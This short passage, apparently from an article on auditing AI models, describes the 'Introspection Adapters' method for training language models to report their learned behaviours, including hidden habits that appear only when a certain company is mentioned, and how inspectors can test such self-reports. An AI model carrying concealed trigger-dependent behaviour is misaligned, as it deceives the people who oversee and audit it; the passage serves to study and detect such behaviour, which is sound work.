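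Researchers can also ask a model directly about its habits. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains language models to report behaviours they have learned. One of its procedures collects many predictions about a model's peculiarities, groups those that match and reduces them to five specific ones. Unlike an outside reader's summary of recorded runs, a self-report could in principle reveal a habit that never appeared in those runs, such as one that only appears when a user mentions a certain company.

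However, a self-report is an output of the model under inspection, and the model may repeat the same mistake each time it answers a question. The inspector can test a specific claim by mentioning the company in some runs but not others, and comparing what the agent does.
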